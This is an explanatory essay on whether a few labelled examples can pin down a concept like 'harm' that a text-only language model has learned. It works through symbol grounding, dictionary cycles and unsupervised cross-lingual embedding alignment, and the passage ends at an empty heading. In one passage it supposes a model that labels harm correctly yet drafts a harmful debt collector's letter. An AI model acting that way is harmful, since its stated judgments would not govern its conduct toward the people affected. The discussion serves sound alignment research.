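# Can a few grounded examples fix the meaning of concepts learned from text?

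## What does it mean to fix a concept with examples?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. In doing so, it learns how people use words, including "harm", "fair" and "honest". These words express value-laden concepts, meaning that applying one is partly making an evaluation. For example, someone who calls an act harmful is already counting something against it. People who build AI systems often want a model to act on such a concept in one particular sense, and giving examples is an easy way to convey that sense.

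Suppose a company has a model that has only ever processed text. The model uses the word "harm" fluently, and can explain how harm differs from offence or write a passable essay on whether a boxer harms his opponent. The designers want it to turn down requests that would lead to harm, so they write twenty short cases, label each one "harm" or "not harm", and train the model on the labels. They label poisoning a well "harm" and a vaccination that hurts "not harm". They hope the model will then sort the next ten thousand cases, most of them nothing like the twenty, the way they would have sorted them.

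Twenty examples are far too few to teach a model what harm is from scratch. They can reasonably be expected to fix the concept only if the model has already learned most of what it needs from text, so that the examples just have to pick out a concept it already has.

### What a model gets from text

Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Linguists formulated this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. It means a reader can learn something about a word without seeing what the word refers to. For example, a reader who has never come across "ongchoi" will guess that it is a leafy green if she sees the word near "garlic" and "rice", in sentences where "spinach" would also fit.

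Language models use arithmetic to exploit the same regularity. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

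The result is an embedding space: the set of vectors by which a model represents words (or texts, or images), with similar items close together. "Close" usually means a small angle. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ the common measure is the cosine,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Older systems store one vector per word. A modern language model computes a fresh one for each occurrence, so the "mouse" that ran and the "mouse" that broke come out differently.

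A single number in such a vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Rotating the whole space changes the numbers but preserves every angle and distance. The text determines a pattern of relations in which "harm" is near "injury" and "damage", somewhat further from "offence", and far from "teaspoon". The pattern doesn't include the things these words refer to, such as actual injuries.

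The pattern contains inferential meaning but seems to lack referential meaning. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) defines inferential meaning in terms of the relations between pieces of text, such as the inference from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning concerns the relation between words and things in the world, such as the relation between "car" and the cars in a car park. People can also have the first without the second. Someone can know from books that a godwit is a wading bird with a long bill and still fail to find one on a mudflat.

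Søgaard thinks it odd to deny that models have the inferential part, and suspects that even the critics who describe them as pure syntax would grant it. The disagreement is about reference. For "harm", reference means the word's extension, the set of cases it applies to. The designers care about the extension because a model that reasons well about harm but misjudges which cases count as harm is no use to them.

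### The octopus

The best-known argument that text cannot supply reference is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). They argue that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

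They illustrate the point with a story. Two English-speaking castaways live on neighbouring islands and write to each other by telegraph over an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and after listening long enough it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways, pretending to be the other. Its messages may look sensible, but when it sends the signal for "coconut", it is not talking about coconuts, because it has learned only from the signals and their order.

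Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered the objects involved. But Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that models already often gave plausible answers to such questions. In their retelling, the octopus answers both castaways, who may never notice that they aren't talking to each other. The claim about reference survives because it never depended on poor performance, and even a flawless imitation could consist of signals that don't refer to anything.

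The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had posed a similar puzzle in 1990, asking whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn the language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He compared this to a merry-go-round, because every look-up leads to more Chinese.

### Anchors

The dictionary puzzle is the more useful of the two because it raises a question with a numerical answer. If looking up words only ever leads to more words, how many would the learner need to know already before look-ups could supply the others?

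*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses a toy dictionary in which "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good". A reader who knows neither word can't learn either from these definitions. If someone shows her what "good", "not" and "thing" refer to, she can work out "bad", then "eatable" (which the toy dictionary defines as "good"), then "fruit" (an "eatable thing"). In general, every closed loop of definitions must contain at least one word she learned in some other way.

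In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) applied the rule to four English dictionaries. They drew an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines and searched for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop. Two learners' dictionaries needed 373 and 452 words. For the much larger Merriam-Webster and WordNet, the smallest sets they found had 1,396 and 1,094 words, which they considered close to the minimum. That is between 1 and 2 per cent of the words in each. A vast number of different sets of the same size would also work.

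These figures are for an idealised learner. The team treated each definition as an unordered collection of content words and used only the first sense of each word, and they say that such a set is enough in principle but not necessarily in practice. A learner can also get from a definition only the information it contains. In the toy dictionary, "apple" and "tomato" are both defined as "red fruit", so a learner who knew every starting word still could not tell them apart.

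An embedding space holds much more information than a dictionary because every word in it has a graded relation to every other word. The reply to the octopus argument is that text supplies this structure, and a few anchors may attach all of it to the world. An anchor is a known pair that ties an item in one space to its counterpart in another space or in the world. For example, the octopus would have an anchor if a coconut dropped into the water just as the cable carried the word "coconut".

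A street map shows why a few examples might be enough. A visitor with an accurate map labelled in a script she cannot read can locate every street once she has matched two landmarks on the map to two buildings in front of her. If the map might be mirrored, she also needs a third landmark that is not on the line between them. An embedding space has hundreds of dimensions instead of two, so it needs more of these matched points, or anchors, but the number required grows with the number of dimensions, not the number of words. If two spaces had exactly the same shape, a few hundred suitable anchors would be enough to match a vocabulary of a million words between them.

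Lining up two landmarks puts everything else in the right place only if the map's proportions are accurate. Suppose the mapmaker squeezed the old quarter to fit the page. The two landmarks would still line up, but the streets in the old quarter would all be in the wrong place, and checking the landmarks would not reveal the error.

"Harm" is also harder to use as a landmark than "coconut", because harm isn't a physical object. A labelled case ties the word to a whole situation, and the label could be about the people, motives or consequences in it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects more generally to treating reference as a link between one isolated word and one isolated thing. Rhee argues that we credit other people with referring to something because they distinguish cases, accept corrections, explain how things relate and return to the same topic later. The simpler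 view probably causes few problems for coconuts, but Rhee's seems more accurate for harm. If Rhee is right, twenty correct labels are weak evidence that a model refers to the right thing.

### Why test this on two languages?

It is hard to measure how well anchors work for "harm", because people disagree about cases like the boxer and there is no answer key. Translation has a similar set-up, but with an answer key.

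Researchers can train one embedding space on English text alone and another on Spanish text alone, with no translations in either, and then look for a map from the English space onto the Spanish one. They call this matching "alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment. The anchors are known translations, such as "dog" and "perro", and a short list of them is called a seed dictionary. To test the map, researchers check how many of the remaining words land on a correct translation, using a bilingual dictionary that the method never used.

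Two things make this a good test. Failure is visible, because a word that lands on the wrong counterpart counts against the method whether or not the result looked reasonable. And the experimenter controls the number of anchors. She can supply five thousand translations, or twenty-five, or none, and see what happens to the score. With none, the method is in roughly the position of the octopus, which is why Søgaard builds a reply to Bender and Koller on the cases where none is enough. (The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has posed the nastier version, with Klingon as his example, in which nobody speaks both languages and the key is missing.)

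### Three separate questions

Even if the designers' model gets all twenty cases right, they could still have any of three problems, each with a different remedy.

The model may have no concept that corresponds to what the designers mean by harm. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's internal states are partly or wholly alien, so that the model tracks features that matter for prediction without dividing up the world as people do. The concept could also be missing for a more ordinary reason. Text contains many people's notions of harm, including a lawyer's and a nurse's, and the designers' own may not be one of them. If the concept is missing, the designers cannot use twenty examples to pick it out and would have to teach it.

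The examples may not select the intended concept over its neighbours. The space might contain both the designers' notion of harm and the narrower notion of bodily injury, and twenty cases that all involve bodies would fit both. Søgaard illustrates the difficulty with two models that learn from the same text. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one does so because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. Only a different sentence, in which Benny does something else or someone else does the slamming, would distinguish the models. The designers similarly need better examples, though possibly not many more.

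A model might classify cases correctly using a concept without being guided by that concept in its other behaviour. For example, it could answer "is this harm?" correctly in every case but, when asked to draft a debt collector's letter, write one that it would itself classify as harm. Its concept would have the right extension but play no part in the drafting. More labelled cases of the same kind would not obviously help. The translation experiments provide evidence about whether two spaces share a structure and whether a few pairs pick out the right match, but not about conduct, because an embedding space does not act.

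### Where the language analogy stops

Søgaard calls reference "weak" when it runs from a word to some representation of the world, and "strong" when it runs to the world itself. A second language is another representation, so a successful match between English and Spanish is evidence of weak reference. The match is very useful to someone who already understands Spanish, but if nobody understood either language, even a perfect match would only link one set of uninterpreted symbols to another. Replacing the Spanish with photographs does not obviously solve this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tying words to sensory representations grounds one sort of representation in another, and leaves open what ties the sensory representations to things.

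This limit matters less for the designers than it might appear to. Their twenty cases are also text, connected to actual harms by the person who wrote and labelled them. The designers want the model's sorting to agree with that person's, which is a match between two representations, as in translation.

The other limit seems more serious. The people who wrote the text already had concepts grounded in experiences such as eating coconuts and getting hurt. That is why text bears the world's imprint, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it in their post, and Rhee concludes that any reference a model has must be inherited from people's dealings with the world. So when an English space and a Spanish space match, part of the explanation is that both groups of speakers had already grounded their concepts, and that they have the same kind of bodies and the same kind of dogs. A match that holds for "dog"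 for this reason may not hold for a concept that plays a different part in each group's life.

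## How much can structure fix without examples?

Suppose an English and a Spanish embedding space have exactly the same shape, so the distance between any two English words equals the distance between their Spanish counterparts. A solver has only the two tables of distances, without any translations, and has to pair up the words so that the distances match.

Write $D_{ij}$ for the distance between English words $i$ and $j$, and $D'$ for the Spanish table. A matching $\pi$ pairs English word $i$ with Spanish word $\pi(i)$, and it fits perfectly if

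$$D_{ij}=D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

The true matching fits perfectly. If a second matching does too, then going from English to Spanish by one and back by the other shuffles the English words without changing any distance between them. Such a shuffle is a symmetry of the shape, so there are exactly as many perfect matchings as symmetries, counting the one that leaves every word in place. If that is the only symmetry, the solver needs no anchors.

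### Hot, cold, wet and dry

Suppose four concepts lie in a plane, with "hot" at (2,0), "cold" at (−2,0), "wet" at (0,1) and "dry" at (0,−1). Hot and cold are 4 apart, wet and dry are 2 apart, and every other pair is √5 (about 2.24) apart. Swapping hot with cold, wet with dry, or both pairs leaves these distances unchanged. A solver that matches words to concepts using only these distances would therefore find four matchings that fit, two of which match the word for hot to the concept cold.

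An anchor for "hot" leaves two possible matchings. It also fixes "cold", the only word at distance 4 from "hot", but "wet" and "dry" can still be swapped. Adding an anchor for "cold" therefore rules out neither matching, while adding one for "wet" leaves only the true matching. Whether two anchors are enough depends on which words they anchor.

If all the texts were about the tropics, "wet" might move to (0.5, 1) in both languages. It would then be 1.80 from "hot" and 2.69 from "cold". Only "hot" and "cold" would be 4 apart, and only "hot" would be 1.80 from "wet", so no swap would preserve the table of distances and structure alone would determine the matching.

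Moving one point was enough because a small change can break a symmetry. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for data that fill a smooth surface, where each model gives every data point its own position. If both models measure distance along that surface, the map between them is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry. Almost all data distributions have none. The paper illustrates this with data spread evenly over a sphere, which any rotation or reflection leaves unchanged. A small bump in the density rules out every symmetry that moves the bump. A second bump leaves only one reflection, and a third, placed off the mirror plane, rules out that reflection too.

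That result is encouraging, but some training methods make matching without pairs harder. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes other vectors apart, which tends to spread the vectors evenly over a sphere. Syrota and colleagues point out that an even spread is the worst case for matching without pairs.

People can also introduce symmetry by choosing examples that are too regular. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) study nine equally spaced, fully saturated hues. These lie on a circle in a standard colour model, so a matching rotated by a ninth of a turn still fits perfectly. Giving the matching program 64 times as many attempts barely helped, and using 72 hues instead of nine would leave the circle just as symmetric. Varying the brightness and saturation broke the symmetry.

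They then tested 93 sets of colour vectors taken from 12 vision models. They split the units of each set into two halves, so the correct matching was known, and matched the colours across the halves without using any known pairs. With the nine tidy hues, 75 per cent of the matchings put many colours far from where they belonged. This fell to 15 per cent with nine colours picked at random, and to 2 per cent with nine chosen to be as asymmetric as possible.

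### Fitting a rotation to anchors

With some known translations, there is a more direct method. Centre both spaces on the origin, and let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be the English vectors of the anchors and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ their Spanish counterparts. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

$$\hat Q=\underset{Q^\top Q=I}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\|Qx_i-y_i\|^2 .$$

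Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, credit the solution to Schönemann in 1966. Since $Q$ leaves lengths alone, minimising the sum is the same as maximising $\sum_i y_i\cdot Qx_i$. Collect the anchors in the matrix $M=\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ and take its singular value decomposition, $M=USV^\top$, which breaks $M$ into an orthogonal map, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another orthogonal map. The quantity to maximise becomes $\sum_j s_j z_{jj}$, where the $s_j$ are the stretch factors and $z_{jj}$ are diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top Q^\top U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the best choice makes them all 1, which gives

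$$\hat Q=UV^\top .$$

In other words, keep the turns and throw away the stretch.

Take the original four concepts, with "wet" back at (0,1), and let the Spanish space be the English one after a quarter turn. The anchor for "hot" pairs (2,0) with (0,2), and the anchor for "wet" pairs (0,1) with (−1,0). Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

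with stretch factors 4 and 1. The map sends "cold" to (0,−2) and "dry" to (1,0), both correct, though neither word had an anchor. With "hot" as the only anchor, the second stretch factor is 0, and the solution could be either the quarter turn or a reflection. Wet and dry are interchangeable again.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with more dimensions. In $d$ dimensions an orthogonal map has $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways in which it can turn. Suppose $k$ anchors are independent, so that none is a combination of the others, and some map sends each one to its counterpart. Following this map with any rotation that leaves the $k$ Spanish anchors in place gives another map that fits equally well. Such a rotation can do anything in the remaining $d-k$ dimensions, so the anchors leave

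$$\frac{(d-k)(d-k-1)}{2}$$

degrees of freedom. Word spaces often have 300 dimensions, which gives 44,850 to begin with. After 25 anchors there are still 37,675, or 84 per cent. A word whose vector points in a random direction has, on average, only a twelfth of its squared length in the part of the space that the anchors control. To fix the map completely takes 300 independent anchors.

If a method translates well with 25 anchors, most of the information must come from the shape of the data. Most of the maps that the anchors allow would place English words in regions with no Spanish words, so the method can reject them. Finding the right map is still a hard search problem, because the method can work out the rotation from the matching or the matching from the rotation, but it starts with neither.

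### When the shapes only roughly agree

No two languages have identical distance tables. At best they are nearly isomorphic, meaning their items have almost the same pattern of distances or neighbours. The earlier guarantee that the true matching fits perfectly therefore no longer holds, and a wrong matching can fit better.

Suppose the English texts are about the tropics, so "wet" lies at (0.5, 1), nearer to "hot", while the Spanish texts come from somewhere cold and rainy, so the Spanish word for "wet" lies at (−0.5, 1), nearer to the word for "cold". The two shapes are mirror images, so the matching that swaps hot with cold fits perfectly, while the true matching has a total squared error of 1.58 over the six distances. A program that looks for the best fit will choose the swap, and the perfect score will seem to confirm that choice.

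An anchor for "hot" rules out that swap, but the true matching still doesn't have the lowest error. The best remaining candidate pairs "wet" with the Spanish word for "dry" and has an error of 0.79, half that of the true matching. Adding a second anchor for "wet" or "dry" gives the true matching the lowest error, but adding one for "cold" does not.

Even then, the shapes differ. If a map puts the other three words in the right places, "wet" lands a full unit away from its counterpart. An unanchored word near "wet" in English, such as "damp", will probably land in the wrong place too. More anchors in the area would correct more individual words, but they can't make the two spaces the same shape.

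Even and colleagues use a simple model to work out how much disagreement a matching without anchors can tolerate. They draw $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, with coordinates of size about 1, then rotate and relabel the points and add noise of size $\sigma$ to each coordinate. If $d$ is at least $2\log n$, the best-fitting matching gets nearly every pair right as the noise goes to zero and the numbers of points and dimensions grow suitably. A million words in 300 dimensions easily meet the condition on $d$. But the guarantee is loose, because one term in the bound on the share of wrong matches is $60\sigma^2$, which already allows 60 per cent of them to be wrong at $\sigma=0.1$. The model also assumes that the noise is independent from word to word, whereas the disagreement in the example above has a direction, which can make a wrong matching look right.

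With few dimensions and many points, how much structure can fix depends on what counts as a mistake. For a million points in five dimensions, matching almost every point exactly requires noise well below about 0.06, but landing close to the right point only requires noise well below about 0.45. Xu and Kanan found the same difference in a published set of 93 colours. Almost every colour ended up near its proper position, but the matching was never exactly right because some pair of nearly identical shades was always swapped. A translator can tolerate confusing "injury" with "damage", but designers who want a model to refuse harmful requests may care about exactly that kind of boundary.

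### A theorem about small anchor sets

A recent theorem seems at first to imply that a few anchors can fix much more. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) considers two models trained by different teams on different data. Each model places images and captions together in its own space, where a large dot product means that an image and a caption match. The theorem gives conditions under which the same orthogonal map carries all of one model's images and captions onto those of the other.

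For two models with $d$ dimensions each, it assumes the following:

- There are $d$ anchor captions and $d$ anchor images, and each set is independent.
- The two models agree on the dot product of every image with every anchor caption, and of every caption with every anchor image.
- The images are varied enough to test the map in all directions, which takes at least $d(d+1)/2$ of them.

The proof uses the fact that an image's dot products with $d$ independent captions determine its vector, much as distances to known landmarks determine a position. Since both models give the same dot products, a fixed linear map must turn one model's image vectors into the other's. All the vectors have length 1, and with enough varied images, the only linear maps that keep every length at 1 are orthogonal. The same map must also relate the two models' caption vectors, because a caption's dot products with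 the anchor images determine its vector.

In 300 dimensions, this means 300 anchors of each kind and at least 45,150 images. The anchor set is small compared with the number of items, but the models have to relate every item to the anchors in the same way, so most of the shared structure is assumed. Gupta and colleagues give a reason to expect this match. If both training sets are selected from one larger pool, and the selection treats images and captions independently, ideally trained models would give the same scores up to a constant.

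They also prove a version for approximate agreement. If the dot products with the anchor captions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a linear map places every image to within

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how independent the anchors are. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and close to 0 when they nearly repeat each other. Even with ideal anchors in 300 dimensions, disagreements of 0.05 allow an error of 0.87 in vectors of length 1. This is a worst case, but the formula shows why twenty near-identical examples of harm would be a poor choice: besides adding little information, they magnify whatever disagreement there is.

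In practice, the models did far better than the worst case. Gupta and colleagues ran photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds through both models and fitted the map by Procrustes. The average cosine between matching image vectors rose from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The map also aligned the captions, though the fit had used no captions. More flexible maps fitted the images more closely but aligned the captions poorly.

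When the team fitted the map on only some of the breeds, accuracy on the others levelled off once the fit included 10 to 15 breeds. A few categories were therefore enough, but with about 80 training photographs per breed, fitting the map may have taken roughly 800 to 1,200 pairs.

### One pair in a hundred

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, varied the number of pairs directly. They took separately trained vision models and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list. The researchers wanted the lists to correspond, so that concept 57 in one model would be the same as concept 57 in another. For some images, the training used the fact that both models had seen the same picture. For the rest, it only pushed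 the overall distributions to match.

They scored how well vectors translate from one model to another, and how consistently the same concept does the same job in both.

| Images with a known pair | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| None | 0.143 | 0.000 |

Using one pair in 100 worked as well as full pairing on translation and better on consistency. The fully paired run left out the distribution matching that the mixed runs included, so this comparison doesn't show that fewer pairs are better. With no pairs, the result was about as bad as not trying to connect the models (0.137 and 0.000).

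The complete failure without pairs is consistent with the mathematical results on symmetry, which concern maps that preserve distances. Here the training compared only overall distributions, and a flexible map can make one set of points match the overall shape of another in many ways, most of which put the individual points in the wrong places. A few pairs rule out most of these maps.

One in 100 is also still a lot of examples. The team used 1.2 million images, so 1 per cent is about 12,000 pairs, or roughly two for each of the 6,144 concepts on a list. The unpaired images made the task easier too. Both models received the same pictures in shuffled order, so each picture had an exact counterpart, which is not the case for two bodies of text in different languages.

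### Translation with no pairs at all

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) doesn't assume that the two sets of texts cover the same subjects, because sperm whales don't discuss everything people do, such as smartphones. It assumes that a correct translator exists, that the learner's candidates include it, and that it never gives different texts the same translation. The learner also needs a measure of how plausible a text is in the target language, which a language model can supply. It then picks the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

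Their small example has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". In the English sentences, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one Welsh sentence, and only "sharks" does in English, so "siarc" is shark. "Eog" appears with "siarc", so it is salmon, and "bennog" must be herring. Without the sentences about sharks eating sharks, "siarc", "eog" and "bennog" could just as well mean salmon, herring and mysidacea.

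For the general case they model each language as a random network of facts, in which an arrow might mean "eats". The target language has $n$ concepts with an average of $d$ facts each, the source language has $r$ of these concepts, and $\alpha$ measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With high probability, after $m$ source sentences, the share of wrong translations is at most of the order of

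$$\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2}+\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log n}{m\,\alpha^2}} .$$

The second term shrinks as the learner reads more. The first doesn't depend on $m$, because it comes from ambiguities in the networks themselves, such as two groups of concepts with the same pattern of arrows. It shrinks only if the languages agree more or contain more facts about each concept. If the agreement halves, it takes four times as many facts per concept to compensate. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, which suggests that a concept with many connections in text needs less outside help than an isolated one.

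Their second model drops the networks and assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator eventually produces nonsense from a sensible text. The error grows with the length of the translator's description, so simple translators are easier to identify. Describing an orthogonal map in 300 dimensions takes about 0.7 million bits, at 16 bits per degree of freedom, compared with about 18 million for an arbitrary pairing of a million words.

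Goldwasser and colleagues say that neither of their models is meant to describe language accurately. They tested the first on networks of about ten concepts, and their bounds show that the data contain the answer but not how long a computer would need to find it. They also suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, a possibility that better data would not remove. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about reference itself with his permutation argument. In the network model, such a faulty translation becomes unlikely when each concept has many connections and the languages agree well. If it did happen, more conversation of the same kind might never expose the mistake, but one known translation of a mistranslated word would.

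## When do word spaces align without parallel data?

Researchers first used many known translations to match the word spaces of real languages, and then found ways to use fewer. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) wanted to fill gaps in dictionaries automatically. They used about 5,000 known translations to fit a linear map, a single matrix that turns any word vector in one language into a position in the other language's space. For English and Spanish, the five words nearest to that position included a correct translation almost 90 per cent of the time.

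More complicated maps did no better, and restricting the map to be orthogonal improved the results. By 2017 one method needed only 25 anchors. Methods that used no parallel data (words or texts known to be translations of each other) still did poorly. Then, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) aligned English and Spanish word spaces without any known translations. Their map was about as accurate as one fitted to 5,000 known translations.

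### Making two clouds overlap

Conneau and colleagues trained a 300-dimensional space for each language on that language's Wikipedia and kept the 200,000 most frequent words. Their method starts by looking for a matrix $W$ that lays the cloud of English vectors over the cloud of Spanish ones. A second network, called the discriminator, receives a vector $z$ and computes the probability $D(z)$ that it is a mapped English vector and not a Spanish one. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce

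$$-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log D(Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j}\log\bigl(1-D(y_j)\bigr),$$

which is small when it identifies both kinds of vector correctly. In alternate steps, training adjusts $W$ to reduce the same expression with the two labels exchanged, which makes the discriminator's answers worse. This back-and-forth is called adversarial training. It has worked if the clouds end up overlapping so closely that the discriminator can do little better than chance.

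The discriminator never compares "dog" with "perro". Making the clouds overlap puts individual words in the right places only because $W$ is restricted. After each step, a small correction keeps $W$ close to orthogonal, so it can rotate the English cloud but can't bend it. Syrota and colleagues' result on symmetry suggests why this might be enough. If the cloud is irregular, only one rotation lines it up with its copy. But the method needs the finer irregularities, since an attempt to match only the two clouds' averages and their spread in each direction failed.

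### Turning a rough map into anchors

The adversarial map gets many common words right, so Conneau and colleagues use it to build a provisional dictionary. They find the nearest Spanish word for each common English word, and vice versa, and keep only the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours. If "perro" is the nearest Spanish word to both "dog" and "hound", but "dog" is the nearest English word to "perro", they keep only the pair "dog" and "perro". They treat these pairs as anchors and solve the Procrustes problem for a new map. The new map gives a better dictionary, which can improve the map again, although rounds after the first usually added less than a point.

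Nearest neighbours have a known defect in spaces with many dimensions. Some vectors, called hubs, are close neighbours of a great many others, so a single hub can come out as the translation of dozens of unrelated words. The team corrects for this with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y).$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped English word and its ten nearest Spanish words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the Spanish word and its ten nearest mapped English words. A hub has a high $r_S$, so its score drops more.

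Suppose a mapped English word has a cosine of 0.60 with a hub and 0.55 with its true translation. If $r_S$ is 0.50 for the hub and 0.35 for the translation, then before subtracting $r_T$ the hub scores 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.70 and the translation scores 1.10 − 0.35 = 0.75. Subtracting $r_T$ lowers both scores equally, so the translation still ranks higher. The term does affect the ranking when Spanish words are matched to English ones, which is also required to find mutual neighbours.

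The usual measure of success is P@1, the share of test words whose top-ranked match is a correct translation. For 1,500 English test words and 200,000 Spanish candidates, the scores in per cent were:

| Map | Nearest neighbour | With hub correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial map alone | 69.8 | 75.7 |
| After Procrustes refinement | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Fitted to 5,000 known translations | 77.4 | 81.4 |

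The final difference of 0.3 points is about five words out of 1,500, so the two approaches perform about equally well. The team suggests that refinement did so well because it can use more anchors than the 5,000 in the fixed dictionary.

Anyone using the method without translations also needs a way to decide when to stop training. Conneau and colleagues translate the 10,000 most frequent English words with the current map and average the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. In their experiments, this average closely tracked the true accuracy. But it only measures fit, and a wrong matching can fit well, as with the tropical and rainy languages in the earlier example.

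### Starting from similarity profiles

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, get a rough first map without adversarial training by comparing the distributions of words' similarities. For every English word, they list its similarity to each English word and sort the list by size. Sorting removes the information about which words the similarities belong to, so they can compare an English list directly with an Italian one. The list for "two" is closer to the list for "due" (two) than to the list for "cane" (dog). If the spaces had exactly the same shape, a word and its translation would have identical lists.

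Real lists agree only roughly. The first English–Italian dictionary made this way was right for 0.52 per cent of words. The average cosine between true translations was 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to known translations.

From this start, the method alternates between fitting the best orthogonal map to the current dictionary and using that map to make a new dictionary. This process, called self-learning, ended with an accuracy of 48 per cent.

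One correct word in 200 is enough, probably because the Procrustes solution adds up a contribution from every pair. The correct pairs all support the same rotation, while the wrong ones support many different rotations and largely cancel out. Some wrong pairs probably also link a word to a neighbour of its true translation, which pulls the map in roughly the right direction. A slightly better map then produces a few more correct pairs, which improve the next map.

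The same feedback can reinforce mistakes. When Artetxe and colleagues began from a random dictionary, all 40 of their runs failed, and in early trials even the similarity lists weren't a good enough start. They fixed this with several changes:

- The program ignores most of the similarities at random, 90 per cent of them at first, so that the dictionary varies from round to round and the search can escape a bad solution.
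- It builds dictionaries from only the 20,000 most frequent words in each language.
- It makes the dictionary in both directions and combines the two.
- It uses the hub correction.

Of these, the hub correction mattered most, since accuracy fell to zero for all four language pairs without it. A hub that enters the dictionary many times draws its partners towards it in the next map, which makes it even more of a hub. Ignoring similarities at random was needed for English with Finnish but made no difference for English with Italian, German or Spanish.

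Artetxe and colleagues also ran the adversarial method ten times on each of their language pairs and counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 5 per cent. For English and Italian, it succeeded three times with its default settings, and the best run reached 45.4 per cent. For English and Spanish, it succeeded six times. Self-learning from similarity lists succeeded in all ten runs on both pairs. The adversarial method's good runs were nearly as accurate as those of self-learning, but it often failed.

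### Why English and Spanish matched so well

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, repeated the adversarial experiment on English and Spanish and got a P@1 of 81.9 per cent. When they replaced the adversarial start with anchors, which were words spelled the same in both languages, P@1 was 82.6 per cent, less than a point higher.

The English and Spanish word spaces did not match exactly. The researchers took ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations and linked nearest neighbours within each language. The pattern of links was the same in both languages for only one sample. The method can evidently work despite many local differences, provided the overall shapes of the spaces are similar.

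Søgaard and colleagues also pointed out how favourable the conditions were. English and Spanish are related languages, and neither adds case endings to its nouns, so each noun has only a few forms. The same program found almost no correct translations between English and Finnish, which has more than ten cases. The English and Spanish spaces also came from the same embedding algorithm with the same settings, trained on Wikipedia, whose editions in the two languages cover many of the same subjects in a similar style.

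The choice of text had a large effect. On English and Italian, Conneau and colleagues scored 66.2 per cent without known translations when the spaces were trained on Wikipedia, but 45.1 per cent when they were trained on general web pages. The score for a map fitted to 5,000 known translations fell almost as far, from 63.7 to 44.9 per cent. Changing the embedding algorithm explained only about two points of the fall. The web pages apparently produced spaces with less similar shapes, and fitting the map to 5,000 known translations did not make up for that.

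These experiments used no parallel data, but by choosing two encyclopaedias, the experimenters supplied some information about what corresponds to what.

### Matching whole texts

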